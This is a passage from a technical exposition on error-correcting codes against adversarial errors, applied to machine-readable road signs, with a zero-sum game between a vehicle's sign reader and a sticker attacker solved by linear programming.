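If an adversary may flip any fraction p of the bits, the codewords have to differ from each other in more than a fraction 2p of their bits. Nobody knows the exact capacity in this case, but there are upper and lower bounds. The lower bound, called the Gilbert-Varshamov bound, is 1 − H(2p). It comes from choosing codewords one at a time and ruling out every string too close to one already chosen. In a code of n bits, each choice rules out roughly 2 to the power H(2p)n of the 2ⁿ strings, so the process can continue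 for at least about 2 to the power (1 − H(2p))n steps.

McEliece, Rodemich, Rumsey and Welch proved an upper limit of H(½ − √(2p(1 − 2p))) in 1977. *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds* (Barg, 2026) describes how two groups, OpenAI and the pair of Alrabiah and Guruswami, improved it in August 2026. Their proofs look entirely different but give the same bound.

Suppose 15% of the bits are wrong. If the errors are random, a thousand bits can carry about 390 bits of message. If an adversary chooses the errors, a thousand bits can carry at least 119, and recent work has lowered the upper limit from about 250 to 248. At 25%, a thousand bits can still carry 189 bits of message if the errors are random, but the upper limit falls to zero if an adversary chooses them. The recent work slightly narrows the uncertainty about the worst case and confirms that an adversary greatly reduces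 how much the code can carry. Gay, Jeronimo and Liu (2026), in *The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds*, have since lowered the upper limit further. They note that the largest codes we can prove to exist are still smaller than the upper limits by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the code.

For codes with large symbols the difference is a factor of two. At rate R, worst-case correction reaches at most a fraction (1 − R)/2 of the symbols, while random errors allow almost 1 − R. A mixture of the two lies in between. Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Decoding of Reed–Solomon and Related Codes for Semi-Adversarial Errors*, let an adversary change some symbols and then replace others with random values. If a is the number of designed errors and r the number of random ones, the decoder can single out the right codeword only if

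2a + r ≤ n − k.

Each designed error therefore uses as much redundancy as two random ones. Decoding succeeds with high probability up to nearly this limit if the code is long and the alphabet is large.

The example code is too small to benefit. It cannot reliably correct three random errors, although n − k = 4 seems to allow it, because a random string has on average 3.2 codewords within three symbols of it and the decoder often could not tell which was right. The Michigan code does better because its alphabet is larger. After four random errors, one more than its correction radius, the true codeword is the only one within four symbols more than 99% of the time. If an attacker chooses the errors, the code still guarantees correction of only three.

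### List decoding

A decoder that cannot tell which codeword is right could return all the plausible ones, a method called list decoding that Elias and Wozencraft proposed in the 1950s. The decoder returns every codeword within a chosen radius larger than the correction radius. Kumar and Ron-Zewi (2026), in *Advances in List Decoding of Polynomial Codes*, describe list decoding as a bridge between the random and adversarial models. Under random errors the list usually contains one codeword, and under designed errors it contains a few. To choose among several codewords, the receiver needs side information about the message.

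Suppose the example decoder lists all codewords within three symbols of the string it receives. For 0023100, the list includes both "speed limit 45", which is two symbols away, and "stop", which is three away. An ordinary camera that detects a red octagon could then identify "stop" as the correct reading.

The list leaves the camera at most seven signs to choose from, instead of 512. Each codeword on the list matches the received string in at least four of the seven places, so L codewords have at least 4L matches in total, an average of at least 4L/7 per place. If we count the pairs of codewords that both match the string at each place and add up the counts, the total is at least 7 × ½ × (4L/7) × (4L/7 − 1). The total is also at most 2 × L(L − 1)/2, because two codewords agree with each other in at most two places, so each pair is counted at most twice. Both bounds can hold only if L is at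 most 7.

With reliable side information, returning a list works better than correcting fewer errors. An attacker has to change four symbols to remove "stop" from the list, the same number as when the decoder corrects only one error. But at p = 0.1, an untouched sign's list omits the true sign only 0.3% of the time, whereas the decoder that corrects one error fails to read 15% of signs. However, the result now depends as much on the camera as on the code, and stickers can fool cameras too.

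Increasing the radius by one symbol, to four, would make the scheme useless, because three matching symbols would then be enough to put a codeword on the list, and any three symbols belong to some codeword. The list could contain up to 35 signs, and for a random string it would contain about 24 on average.

How far the radius can grow before lists become unmanageable has been a central question about long Reed-Solomon codes. A safe limit for any code is the Johnson radius, the fraction

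1 − √(1 − δ), where δ = d/n.

For the example code, this limit is 0.466, or 3.26 symbols, so a radius of three is within it. Since the 1990s, efficient algorithms have reached this limit for all Reed-Solomon codes. The ultimate limit is the fraction 1 − R, twice what ordinary decoding can correct in the worst case. *Algebra in Algorithmic Coding Theory* (2025) says the doubling comes "at the expense of leaving the receiver with the task" of choosing from the list.

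In *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (September 2026), Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that approaches 1 − R when the alphabet is a sufficiently large prime field, where arithmetic wraps around at a prime number. They developed it with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A follow-up, *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (2026), states the condition more generally as p > k, where p is the alphabet's characteristic, the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0.

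Codes on signs fail this condition because symbols made of bits normally use arithmetic with characteristic 2, while k is 3 in the example and 6 on the Michigan signs. The condition can't simply be dropped, since Alrabiah, Goyal and Guruswami (2026) proved in *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes* that some long codes of low characteristic have very large lists just beyond the Johnson radius. The older limit is therefore still the right one for planning road signs, and the new results would matter only for a much longer code over a different alphabet.

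### Secrets shared by sender and receiver

The worst-case model assumes that the adversary knows everything about the code and the message. An arbitrarily varying channel is a more general model in which an adversary, usually called the jammer, sets the channel's state for each symbol. Blackwell, Breiman and Thomasian introduced it as a game in which the sender and receiver can use mixed strategies, by choosing their code at random and hiding the choice from the jammer. In the scheme of Sayin and colleagues, by contrast, the code is public and only the alerts are random.

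A public linear code is especially vulnerable because, as Dey and colleagues point out, a jammer can use the same errors against every codeword. In the example, an attacker who added 0023100, symbol by symbol, to any of the 512 signs would cause a misread. The agency could make the code secret by shuffling the seven symbols in a secret order, multiplying each by a secret non-zero symbol and adding another secret symbol to the result. A vehicle that knows the secrets would undo these steps before decoding.

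An attacker can still change three printed symbols, but he no longer knows which errors the decoder will see. To him, they are a random choice from the 12,005 patterns, so he causes a misread 12.2% of the time instead of every time, leaving natural errors aside. His highest possible misread rate is 28.2%, with five changes, and the rest of his attempts end in decoding failures that the vehicle can detect. The chance that five changes produce a valid codeword is only 147 in 352,947, or 0.04%.

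For long binary codes, shared secrets can raise the capacity against worst-case bit flips to 1 − H(p), the same as for random ones. *Myopic adversaries in the Gaussian channel* (2012), a blog post, attributes this result to Langberg (2004) and adds that it does not hold for channels in general. *Channel coding against quantum jammers via minimax* (2025) gives a related classical result for a jammer who can vary the channel from one symbol to the next. With unlimited shared randomness, the capacity is the same as if the channel were unknown but fixed.

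For road signs, the secret is hard to keep because every vehicle that reads the signs needs it, so an attacker could buy a vehicle and extract it. The secret also has to differ from sign to sign. Otherwise, an attacker who doesn't know how the scrambling works can still photograph a genuine speed-limit sign and paste a copy of its code over a stop sign.

Other versions of the model limit what the jammer can see or do. A causal jammer sees each symbol only as the sender transmits it, and a myopic one sees a noisy copy. In *Sliding Window Adversarial Channels*, Dey, Jaggi and colleagues (2025) require the limit on the jammer's changes to hold within every short stretch of the codeword and show that this helps the sender. These assumptions suit radio better than signs, because someone who attacks a sign can photograph the whole code before designing the attack, and a sticker concentrates its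 changes in one place.

Letting the receiver refuse to decode is more useful for signs. In *Authentication over Arbitrarily Varying Channels with Causal Adversaries* (2026), the channel has a normal state with no adversary, and the receiver returns either a message or "REJECT", which signals that an adversary is present. A vehicle that reports tampering makes the same kind of decision, but its code is public and the attacker has seen every symbol.

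### Adversaries with limited computing power

A model can also let the attacker see everything but limit his computing power. The computer scientist Richard Lipton argues in the blog post *worst case complexity* (2009) that real inputs seldom come from an all-powerful adversary but are usually not random either, and that there must be a model in between. For a channel, the adversary in such a model can choose any errors he can find with a reasonable amount of computation.

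With this restriction, the shared secret can be short, because both sides can use it to generate a long sequence that looks random to anyone with limited computing power. Some codes need no shared secret. *Oblivious Deletion Codes* (2025) cites 2022 work by Shaltiel and Silbak on codes that reach the random-error capacity against any channel that a polynomial-size circuit can simulate. The size of such a circuit grows no faster than a fixed power of the code's length.

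These results concern long codes, where searching all error patterns would take far too long. The example has only 12,005 three-symbol patterns, and a laptop can test every one in a moment, so the restriction does not protect a short public code.

With digital signatures, the agency signs each message with a private key, and vehicles check the signature with a public key that need not be secret. Micali, Peikert, Sudan and Wilson combined signatures with list decoding: the receiver makes a list of candidates and keeps only the one with a valid, current signature. The signature supplies the side information that list decoding needs, provided the attacker cannot forge it. The attacker can still copy a signed message from another road sign unless the signature also covers the sign's location. The main obstacle is space, since a common type of signature takes 512 bits, while the message on a Michigan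 sign has 48 and the message in the example has nine.

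## Setting up the game between reader and attacker

A short public code cannot prevent a misread once an attacker changes three symbols, but a vehicle can still call for an inspection when a reading looks suspicious. Sayin and colleagues treat the decision to call as a game between the attacker and the vehicle's sign reader. To set up the game, a designer has to specify what each side can do, how bad each outcome is for each side, and who moves first.

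### What each side can choose

The attacker picks a sign and a string to put in place of its codeword. In the running example, he has 512 signs and 2,097,152 strings, or about a billion combinations. He may choose among them at random. Natural errors then affect the altered sign just as they would a genuine one, and the reader receives the result.

The reader picks an alert rule, which sets the probability of raising an alert at each mismatch count. In the example, the rule covers counts of 0, 1 and 2 in the June version of the paper, but only 1 and 2 in the January version. It doesn't need a probability for a decoding failure, because the reader then already knows that something is wrong.

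A rule based on the whole received string would need a separate probability for each of the 552,448 strings the decoder accepts. The paper's longest code has 15 symbols drawn from an alphabet of 16, which gives about 10¹⁸ possible strings, but its alert rule has only seven probabilities.

Using the mismatch count also simplifies the attacker's side. If natural errors treat all symbols alike, an attack's outcome depends only on how far the new string is from each codeword. In the example code, the distance to the nearest codeword and the number of codewords exactly three symbols away determine the full list of distances, though not which codeword is at which distance. Grouping the billion combinations by these two numbers and the number of symbols changed leaves fewer than a hundred cases.

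The drawback is that the rule doesn't use where the mismatches are or which other signs are close. The positions are useful evidence because a sticker tends to alter neighbouring symbols. Nearby signs are useful too. Every string with a mismatch count of 2 is three symbols away from one or two other codewords, and a more detailed rule could trigger an alert more often when one of them is "stop".

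### The attacker's four kinds of action

Sayin and colleagues sort the attacker's actions by where the resulting string lies. The attacker can leave the sign alone, make a change within the correction radius, produce an undecodable string, or produce one that decodes to another codeword. The table shows what a vehicle reads in each case when the sign is a stop sign and each symbol has a one-in-ten chance of a natural error. Any wrong sign counts as a misread.

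| Action | String on the sign | Correct reading | Decoding failure | Misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0000000 | 97.4% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Change within the correction radius | 0023000 | 60.0% | 35.2% | 4.9% |
| Change to an undecodable string | 1110000 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% |
| Change into another codeword's region (three symbols) | 0023100 | 2.8% | 35.2% | 62.0% |
| Change into another codeword's region (five symbols) | 0023113 | under 0.01% | 2.2% | 97.8% |

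Without natural errors, the decoder would always repair 0023000 and reject 1110000. Natural errors give the attacker a reason to consider both strings. The string 0023000 is three symbols away from "speed limit 45", so one natural error that produces a matching symbol brings it close enough to be misread. By changing only two symbols, the attacker makes a misread about 14 times as likely as on an untouched sign.

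The string 1110000 works better because it is three symbols away from "stop" and from six other codewords, and one suitable error can move it into the region of any of those six. In good conditions, with an error rate of one in a hundred, the misread probabilities fall to 0.4% for 0023000 and 2.5% for 1110000, so these attacks suit an attacker who can wait for bad weather.

### The cost function

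The June version gives the reader a cost, which the attacker tries to maximize. With the paper's four weights written as w₁ to w₄, it is

cost = w₁M + w₂L + w₃F − w₄S.

- M is the probability of a missed detection, meaning that the string decodes and the reader raises no alert. Its weight reflects the lost chance to prevent future attacks.
- L is the probability of a wrong or failed reading of the attacked sign.
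- F is the probability of a false alarm on an untouched sign.
- S is the number of symbols the attacker changes. It has a minus sign because the reader wants deception to take as many changes as possible.

If the attacker chooses at random among several actions, M, L and S are averages over them.

The alert rule affects only M and F. An alert sends someone to inspect the sign, but the vehicle has already misread it, so L stays the same.

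The next table applies this formula to the five actions above. The rule always alerts when the mismatch count is 2 and never otherwise. The weights are 10 for each of M, L and F, and 1 for each changed symbol, as in the January paper's example for this code.

| String on the sign | Missed detection | Wrong or failed reading | False alarms | Symbols changed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
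| 0000000 | 8.50 | 0.26 | 1.27 | 0 | 10.03 |
| 0023000 | 0.17 | 4.00 | 1.27 | −2 | 3.45 |
| 1110000 | 0.03 | 9.72 | 1.27 | −3 | 8.02 |
| 0023100 | 0.17 | 9.72 | 1.27 | −3 | 8.17 |
| 0023113 | 8.50 | 10.00 | 1.27 | −5 | 14.78 |

(Some totals differ by 0.01 from the sum of the rounded entries.)

Against this rule, the attacker does best by copying the whole speed-limit code. The rule catches most of the partial copies that decode, because they usually produce a mismatch count of 2. A complete copy produces the same mismatch counts as a genuine sign.

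The false-alarm column is the same in every row because F concerns signs the attacker has not touched. This makes the January version equivalent to a zero-sum game.

### From separate costs to a zero-sum game

In the January version, the attacker pays 1 for each symbol he changes, pays a penalty if the reader detects him and gains from a wrong or failed reading:

attacker's cost = S − w₂L + w₁D,

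where D is the probability of detection, including every decoding failure. The reader's cost is the opposite of this, plus the cost of false alarms:

reader's cost = −(attacker's cost) + w₃F.

The two costs do not add up to zero, because false alarms hurt the reader without helping the attacker. But the attacker cannot influence F, which depends only on the alert rule and natural errors. For any given alert rule, subtracting w₃F from his cost lowers the cost of all his actions by the same amount, so his best action stays the same. His cost is then the negative of the reader's, which makes the game zero-sum.

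The June version is nearly the same game. A string is either detected or missed, so D = 1 − M, and rewarding the reader for a detection differs from penalizing a miss only by a constant. If w₄ is 1 and the rule never alerts at a count of 0, both versions rank all alert rules in the same order. The main addition in June is the option of alerting at 0, which works as a random spot check on signs that look perfect.

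Dropping a term in this way is safe for the attacker's cost because he moves second, but it is not generally safe for the cost of the side that moves first. In the smuggling example, the $4,000 boat fee does not affect the state's loss. If the inspector and the smuggler choose at the same time, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone, when the inspector searches the bridge on 85% of days and the smuggler uses it a quarter of the time. The state then loses $7,500 a day on average. If the inspector instead commits in advance to searching the bridge on slightly less than 85% of days, the bridge becomes the smuggler's better choice, and the state's average loss falls to about $4,500 a day.

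If we subtracted the fee from the state's loss to make the game zero-sum, we would miss this advantage, because the inspector's commitment influences whether the smuggler hires a boat. The term w₄S raises the same issue. It is reasonable if the agency benefits when an attack takes more changes. Otherwise, the agency's actual loss can exceed the value of the game by up to 7w₄, because the attacker can change seven symbols.

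### Who moves first, and what the attacker knows

Sayin and colleagues have the reader commit to its alert rule first and let the attacker see it, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once an attacker learns the secret. In a zero-sum game, an attacker who knows less can't do more damage than one who knows the rule, so a limit on damage calculated against the informed attacker also holds against less informed ones.

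Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker has perfect knowledge of a classifier. They developed efficient ways for an attacker to learn enough to defeat a linear classifier, and tested the methods on spam data. Their results weaken the objection for road signs, because an attacker can also learn the alert rule by testing stickers on a replica, so it is safer to assume he already knows it.

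As in the smuggling example, the attacker may know the probabilities but not the outcome of each random draw. He normally cannot foresee the outcomes because he puts up his sticker before the vehicles arrive and each vehicle makes its own draw.

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) makes the same distinction but gives the opposite advice. It studies people, such as loan applicants, who change their features to get a favourable decision from a classifier that the lender updates over time. If applicants see only the probabilities with which the lender picks each classifier, the number of mistakes the lender makes beyond those of the best fixed classifier can grow in proportion to the number of applicants. This growth can fall to roughly the square root of the number of applicants if the lender draws a classifier and shows it to each applicant.

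One reason is that the lender can sometimes draw a classifier that accepts everyone. Applicants who see this have no reason to change their features, so the lender learns the true ones. Revealing the draw has no such benefit for a sign reader with a fixed rule, and in a zero-sum game it can only help the attacker.

### Earlier games between classifiers and adversaries

The sign papers build on fifteen years of research, much of it about spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) gave the spam filter and the spammer separate costs, including a cost for each feature the spammer changes. The spammer makes the lowest-cost changes that get a message past a standard filter, provided they cost less than he gains. The filter then adapts to those changes. This model is a weak basis for a guarantee because the spammer assumes that the filter is unaware of him, and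 he could change his method again after it adapts.

Sayin and colleagues write that Dalvi and colleagues did not study any notion of equilibrium. This is slightly unfair, since Dalvi and colleagues state a theorem that a Nash equilibrium exists when each possible change has a cost of either one unit or infinity. They did not pursue the equilibrium because calculating it requires the probability of every possible message and because real opponents seldom play optimally. The second reason is weaker in a zero-sum game, where the limit on the defender's loss holds however the opponent plays.

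*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) gives conditions for exactly one Nash equilibrium when players choose simultaneously and their goals are not fully opposed. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) shows that a defender can rely on the equilibrium strategy only if the equilibrium is unique, the adversary also plays its equilibrium strategy, and the adversary knows nothing about the defender's choice. A road-sign attacker who can test a replica violates the last condition, which is a good reason for the reader to commit first.

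Committing first usually makes the calculation harder. The leader has to solve an optimization problem whose constraints include the follower's own optimization problem, and Brückner and Scheffer note that even the simplest linear problems of this kind are NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, avoid this difficulty in the special case where the follower balances the squared error of a prediction, measured against the result he wants, against the squared size of his changes to the data. The game then reduces to a least-squares problem on a sphere, and their algorithm finds the best solution. Their method does not suit road signs, where replacing a 0 with a 7 is no larger a change than replacing it with a 1. However, a linear program can solve the sign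 game because it is zero-sum and has few alert probabilities.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) relaxes the assumption that the follower is fully rational by replacing ordinary payoffs with ones based on prospect theory, a psychological account in which losses weigh more than equal gains. It proves that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists if both sides choose from closed and bounded sets and the relevant functions are continuous. Such a model could help an agency that understands its attackers' psychology, but the agency can still rely on the zero-sum limit without that understanding.

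The closest predecessor is Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio's *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016). In their model, the attacker keeps the reward from an attack even if the defender detects it, but he incurs a fixed penalty for being detected. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's, minus a penalty for false alarms. They use the same argument about false alarms to show that their game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, although their players move simultaneously.

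The main result is that the defender loses nothing by considering only threshold rules, which flag everything whose reward to an attacker is at or above some level. The defender chooses the level at random. With 20 possible attacks, there are about a million ways to decide which to flag, but only 21 thresholds.

A small example shows why thresholds are enough. Suppose three attacks earn $2,000, $3,000 and $5,000, and detection costs the attacker $10,000. He is indifferent between the attacks only if the probability of detection is 10 percentage points higher for the second than for the first, and 20 points higher for the third than for the second. These probabilities rise with the reward, and a random threshold can produce any set of probabilities that does.

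This result does not carry over to signs because the defender has to see the attack to know its reward, and a sign reader sees only what remains after natural errors. It might receive 0023100 because an attacker changed three symbols, or because he changed five and natural errors altered two of them. The attacker's costs differ, but the received string is the same, so the reader cannot compare the reward with a threshold. A designer also cannot replace the reward with the mismatch count and assume that alerts should become more frequent as the count rises, because one of the optimal rules in the January paper alerts less often at two or three mismatches than at one.

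### Common modelling mistakes

Many mistakes become visible when a designer works out the attacker's best action and asks whether a real attacker would choose it.

If the attacker gains by doing nothing, that suggests a problem with how the game is set up. In the cost table, the reader's cost is 10.03 for an untouched sign, which is higher than for the successful three-symbol attack in the row for 0023100. This happens because the June cost function penalizes a missed detection even when there was no attack to detect. If the penalty applied only to altered signs, the cost in the first row would be 1.53.

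Setting the weight on changed symbols, w₄, too high can also make not attacking look like the attacker's best choice. With the weights in the June paper's numerical examples, changing three symbols lowers the attacker's payoff by 300, while an undetected misread raises it by at most 200, so in the model it is never worthwhile to change three or more symbols. An extra symbol on a printed sticker costs almost nothing, so w₄ should normally be small.

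If the attacker seems indifferent between spoiling a sign and changing its meaning, the model probably gives failures and misreads the same weight. This is why 1110000 and 0023100 have nearly equal totals in the table, even though the second causes far more misreads. If a misread counted 40 and a failure 10, the totals would be about 13 and 27. The game would still be zero-sum as long as both sides used the new weights.

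When a rule calls for inspection even at a mismatch count of 0, the designer has often forgotten how rare attacks are. The cost function assumes that an attack is certain, so w₃ has to account for the many untouched signs. Dritsoula and colleagues do this by multiplying the cost of a false alarm by (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of facing an attacker. If one sign in 10,000 is under attack and a needless inspection costs $50, w₃ should be about $500,000. If the designer enters $50 instead and sets the cost of a missed attack at $20,000, the model will wrongly favor inspecting every sign.

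The model must also match what an alert does. If vehicles slow down as soon as they raise an alert, the alert prevents some of the harm from a misread, so L should count less when there is one. If the designer leaves L unchanged, more alerts will never reduce the predicted harm from misreads, even though they reduce the actual harm in road tests.

Another mistake is to add natural errors to genuine signs but assume the attacker's string arrives intact. The model will then predict that two changed symbols can never cause a misread. Tests in poor light would contradict that prediction, because the string 0023000 causes a misread in about 5% of readings at the higher error rate.

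Finally, a programmer may generate the "random" alert from the received string, so that the same string always gets the same answer. An attacker can then try strings on a replica until he finds one that the vehicle misreads without raising an alert. In testing, repeated readings of the same string will either always raise an alert or never do, even when the rule calls for a mixture.

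## Solving the game and stating the guarantee

To solve the game, a designer looks for the alert rule that minimizes how much an attacker who knows the rule can gain. Normally a computer does this, but the running example is small enough to solve by hand if the payoffs are simple.

### A game small enough to solve by hand

Suppose the attacker gains 10 from a misread and loses 1 for each symbol he changes. An alert cancels the gain but not the losses. He gains nothing from a decoding failure, because the vehicle then always calls for an inspection. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the vehicle reads an attacked sign exactly as he left it, so natural errors affect only genuine signs.

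Codewords differ in at least five places, so the attacker has only three attacks worth considering. He can change three symbols and leave a mismatch count of 2, change four and leave a count of 1, or change five and leave a count of 0. Any other attack costs more for the same mismatch count or ends in a decoding failure. If a₀, a₁ and a₂ are the alert probabilities at counts of 0, 1 and 2, the three attacks earn

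- three symbols: 10(1 − a₂) − 3
- four symbols: 10(1 − a₁) − 4
- five symbols: 10(1 − a₀) − 5

Without alerts, these come to 7, 6 and 5, so the attacker changes three symbols.

The vehicle should first lower the payoff of the attack that earns the most. Alerting with probability 0.1 at a mismatch count of 2 reduces it from 7 to 6, which equals the payoff of the four-symbol attack. To lower both payoffs further, the vehicle has to raise the alert probabilities for counts of 1 and 2 together. At a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.2, both attacks earn 5, as does copying the whole codeword. Lowering the attacker's payoff below 5 would require the vehicle to question readings with no mismatches, which about 93% of genuine signs produce at an error rate of 0.01.

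At the same error rate, the rule with probabilities 0, 0.1 and 0.2 causes a false alarm on about 0.7% of genuine signs. Of these signs, 6.6% have a mismatch count of 1 and 0.2% have a count of 2, so the false-alarm rate is 0.1 × 6.6% + 0.2 × 0.2%.

This game, with rewards of 7, 6 and 5 and a detection penalty of 10, is a case of the one Dritsoula and colleagues solved. Their result about random thresholds holds here because, without natural errors on attacked signs, the vehicle can infer the reward from the mismatch count. The vehicle can carry out the rule by ignoring all mismatches 80% of the time, alerting only at two mismatches 10% of the time, and alerting at one or two the remaining 10%.

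### What a false alarm has to cost

Whether 5 is the right place to stop depends on the price of false alarms. Let the reader's total cost be the attacker's payoff plus c times the probability of a false alarm. Each step down in the attacker's payoff requires 0.1 more alert probability at one or more counts:

- From 7 to 6, the reader adds 0.1 at a count of 2. This causes false alarms on 0.02% of genuine signs and is worth it if c is below about 5,000.
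- From 6 to 5, the reader adds 0.1 at counts of 1 and 2. This causes false alarms on another 0.68% and is worth it if c is below about 147.
- Below 5, the reader adds 0.1 at every count for each further point. This causes false alarms on another 10% and is worth it only if c is below about 10.

The best rule therefore stays the same over wide ranges of c and changes abruptly between them:

| Cost of a false alarm, c | Alert probabilities at counts 0, 1, 2 | Attacker's best payoff | False alarms |
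|---|---|---|---|
| below 10 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0 | 51% |
| 10 to 147 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 147 to 5,000 | 0, 0, 0.1 | 6 | 0.02% |
| above 5,000 | 0, 0, 0 | 7 | 0% |

In the first row the attacker gains nothing by attacking, so more alerts would be wasted. The drawback is that half of the genuine signs are inspected.

To find c, an agency multiplies the cost of a false alarm by the number of genuine signs per attacked sign, as with the weight w₃. If a misread does $20,000 of damage and a needless inspection costs $50, the inspection costs 0.025 on the scale where a misread costs 10. If one sign in 5,000 is under attack, c is about 125 and the second row applies. If one in 10,000 is, c is about 250 and the third row applies. The agency does not need a precise estimate of the attack rate, only whether it is above or below about one in 5,900.

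The range also depends on the weather. At an error rate of 0.1, genuine signs have mismatches so often that the same rule causes false alarms on about 6% of them, and the rule is best only for c between about 10 and 20.

### What the guarantee says

An attacker who knows the rule can expect to gain at most 5, whatever the sign and however many symbols they change. An error-correcting code gives no such bound, because its guarantee covers at most two changed symbols.

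But the limit applies to the attacker's average net gain and doesn't guarantee a correct reading. The alert rule reduces the attacker's gain from some misreads but doesn't prevent any. A three-symbol attack turns "stop" into "speed limit 45" every time and escapes an alert 80% of the time. A five-symbol attack never triggers an alert.

The limit of 5 is what the attacker gains by copying a whole codeword (10 − 5). The rule has no effect on that attack, so the limit doesn't measure how well the rule detects attacks. The rule ensures that the two attacks requiring less effort gain the attacker no more than a full copy does.

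A vehicle could instead reject any reading with a mismatch, which is the strictest way to trade correction for detection. The next table compares the attacker's payoffs.

| Attack | No alerts | Alerts at 0, 0.1, 0.2 | Every mismatch rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three symbols | 7 | 5 | −3 |
| Four symbols | 6 | 5 | −4 |
| Five symbols | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Genuine signs flagged or rejected, error rate 0.01 | none | 0.7% | 6.8% |

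Both defences limit the attacker to 5, but the alert rule causes a tenth of the trouble on genuine signs, so it is clearly better in the game. Its advantage for road safety is less clear, because the strict reader prevents all misreads from three or four changed symbols and the alert rule prevents none. This difference doesn't affect the result of the game, where an attacker who can change three symbols will change five whenever that gives a higher payoff. A real attacker who has only one small sticker, or who has not worked out the code, may be unable to change five.

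As a compromise, the vehicle could always alert at a count of 2, instead of one time in five. It would then catch every three-symbol attack, and false alarms would rise only from 0.70% to 0.86% of genuine signs. This change brings no benefit in the small game, because the attacker's best payoff is still 5.

The extra alerts help once natural errors affect attacked signs too. At an error rate of 0.01, the simple rule still keeps all three attacks between 4.6 and 5, so the limit still holds, but the rule is no longer the best one. With c = 100, the best rule always alerts at a count of 2 and alerts one time in twenty at a count of 1. Only one genuine sign in 500 has a count of 2, but natural errors give a sign with four changed symbols that count about 6% of the time, so a count of 2 is now good evidence of that attack as well. The reader's total cost falls from 5.63 to 5.48. The small game's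 cost is therefore nearly right, but its probabilities are not, so a designer should not copy its rule onto a real vehicle.

### Why no other rule does better

The attacker's side of the game provides a check on the solution. Take c = 100, and suppose the attacker chooses at random, changing three symbols 2% of the time, four symbols 66% of the time and five symbols 32% of the time. Against this mixture, the reader has nothing to gain from changing its rule:

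- Always alerting at a count of 1 would take 10 × 0.66 = 6.6 from the attacker and cost 100 × 0.066 = 6.6 in false alarms.
- Always alerting at a count of 2 would take 0.2 and cost 0.2.
- Always alerting at a count of 0 would take 3.2 and cost 93.

The reader's total cost is therefore at least 0.02 × 7 + 0.66 × 6 + 0.32 × 5 = 5.70 under any rule. The rule with probabilities 0, 0.1 and 0.2 keeps the total cost to at most 5 + 100 × 0.007 = 5.70, whatever the attacker does. These bounds are equal, so neither side can improve on its choice.

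The attacker leaves a count of 1 about 33 times as often as a count of 2, which is also the ratio among genuine signs. If he left a count of 2 more often than that, an alert at 2 would do more good than its false alarms do harm, and the reader would always raise one. Dritsoula and colleagues found that, in general, the attacker copies the distribution of normal behaviour, but only over the attacks with the highest payoff.

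By the minimax theorem, the two numbers are equal in every zero-sum game in which each side has a finite number of choices and may choose at random. The lowest limit the defender can put on the attacker's gain when the attacker knows the defender's probabilities equals the most the attacker can secure when the defender knows the attacker's probabilities. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, credits John von Neumann with the first proof, in 1928.

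For the sign reader, the theorem means the order of moves doesn't matter. An agency that publishes its alert probabilities does no worse than one that keeps them secret from an equally capable attacker. *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2023) uses the same fact for a defender who places imperfect sensors in a network. In that paper's game, both sides move simultaneously, but the solution also applies to an attacker who watches the inspections before choosing a target.

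### The linear program

Larger games need a computer, and the usual tool is a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when the variables have to satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The small game with c = 100 becomes: choose a₀, a₁, a₂ and v to minimise

v + 100 × (0.932a₀ + 0.066a₁ + 0.002a₂),

subject to

v ≥ 7 − 10a₂, v ≥ 6 − 10a₁, v ≥ 5 − 10a₀, v ≥ 0,

with each probability between 0 and 1. The variable v stands for the attacker's best payoff. Each attack contributes one inequality, and the last one covers not attacking. Adding natural errors or other attacks changes the numbers and lengthens the list, but the problem keeps the same form.

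Sayin and colleagues use a more compact textbook form, which the smuggling example illustrates. There the smuggler stands to gain $30,000 at the bridge or $10,000 at the ferry. Let x be the probability of searching the bridge divided by the value of the game, and y the probability of searching the ferry divided by the same value, in thousands of dollars. The smuggler's average gain from either crossing can be no more than the value, so after the division

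30y ≤ 1 and 10x ≤ 1.

The two probabilities add up to 1, so x + y equals 1 divided by the value, and the inspector wants this sum to be as large as possible. It is largest when x = 1/10 and y = 1/30, which gives 4/30. The value is therefore 30/4 = 7.5, or $7,500, and the probability of searching the bridge is 7.5 × 1/10 = 3/4, as before.

The division works only if the value is positive. If some payoffs are negative, the designer can first add the same constant to every payoff. Von Stengel shows that this raises the value by that constant and does not change the best strategies.

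Every linear program also has a dual, a second linear program that here gives the attacker's best mixture. In October 1947, George Dantzig described his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with what Dantzig called an "eye-popping" lecture on duality, the theory of such pairs. Von Neumann conjectured that this theory was equivalent to his minimax theorem. Duality easily proves the minimax theorem, and an agency needs only that direction. The standard proof of the other direction, which Dantzig published in 1951, had a gap that others later closed.

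To fit the textbook form, Sayin and colleagues treat an alert rule as a random choice among rules that, at each mismatch count, either always alert or never alert. There are 8 such rules for the running example and 128 for their longest code with three message symbols. The form with v above avoids this growth because it needs only one variable per mismatch count plus one for v, which makes 4 variables for the running example and 8 for the longer code.

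### Grouping attacks

The number of inequalities is a bigger problem, since the attacker in the running example has about a billion combinations of sign and string. Sayin and colleagues reduce this number in two steps without changing the solution.

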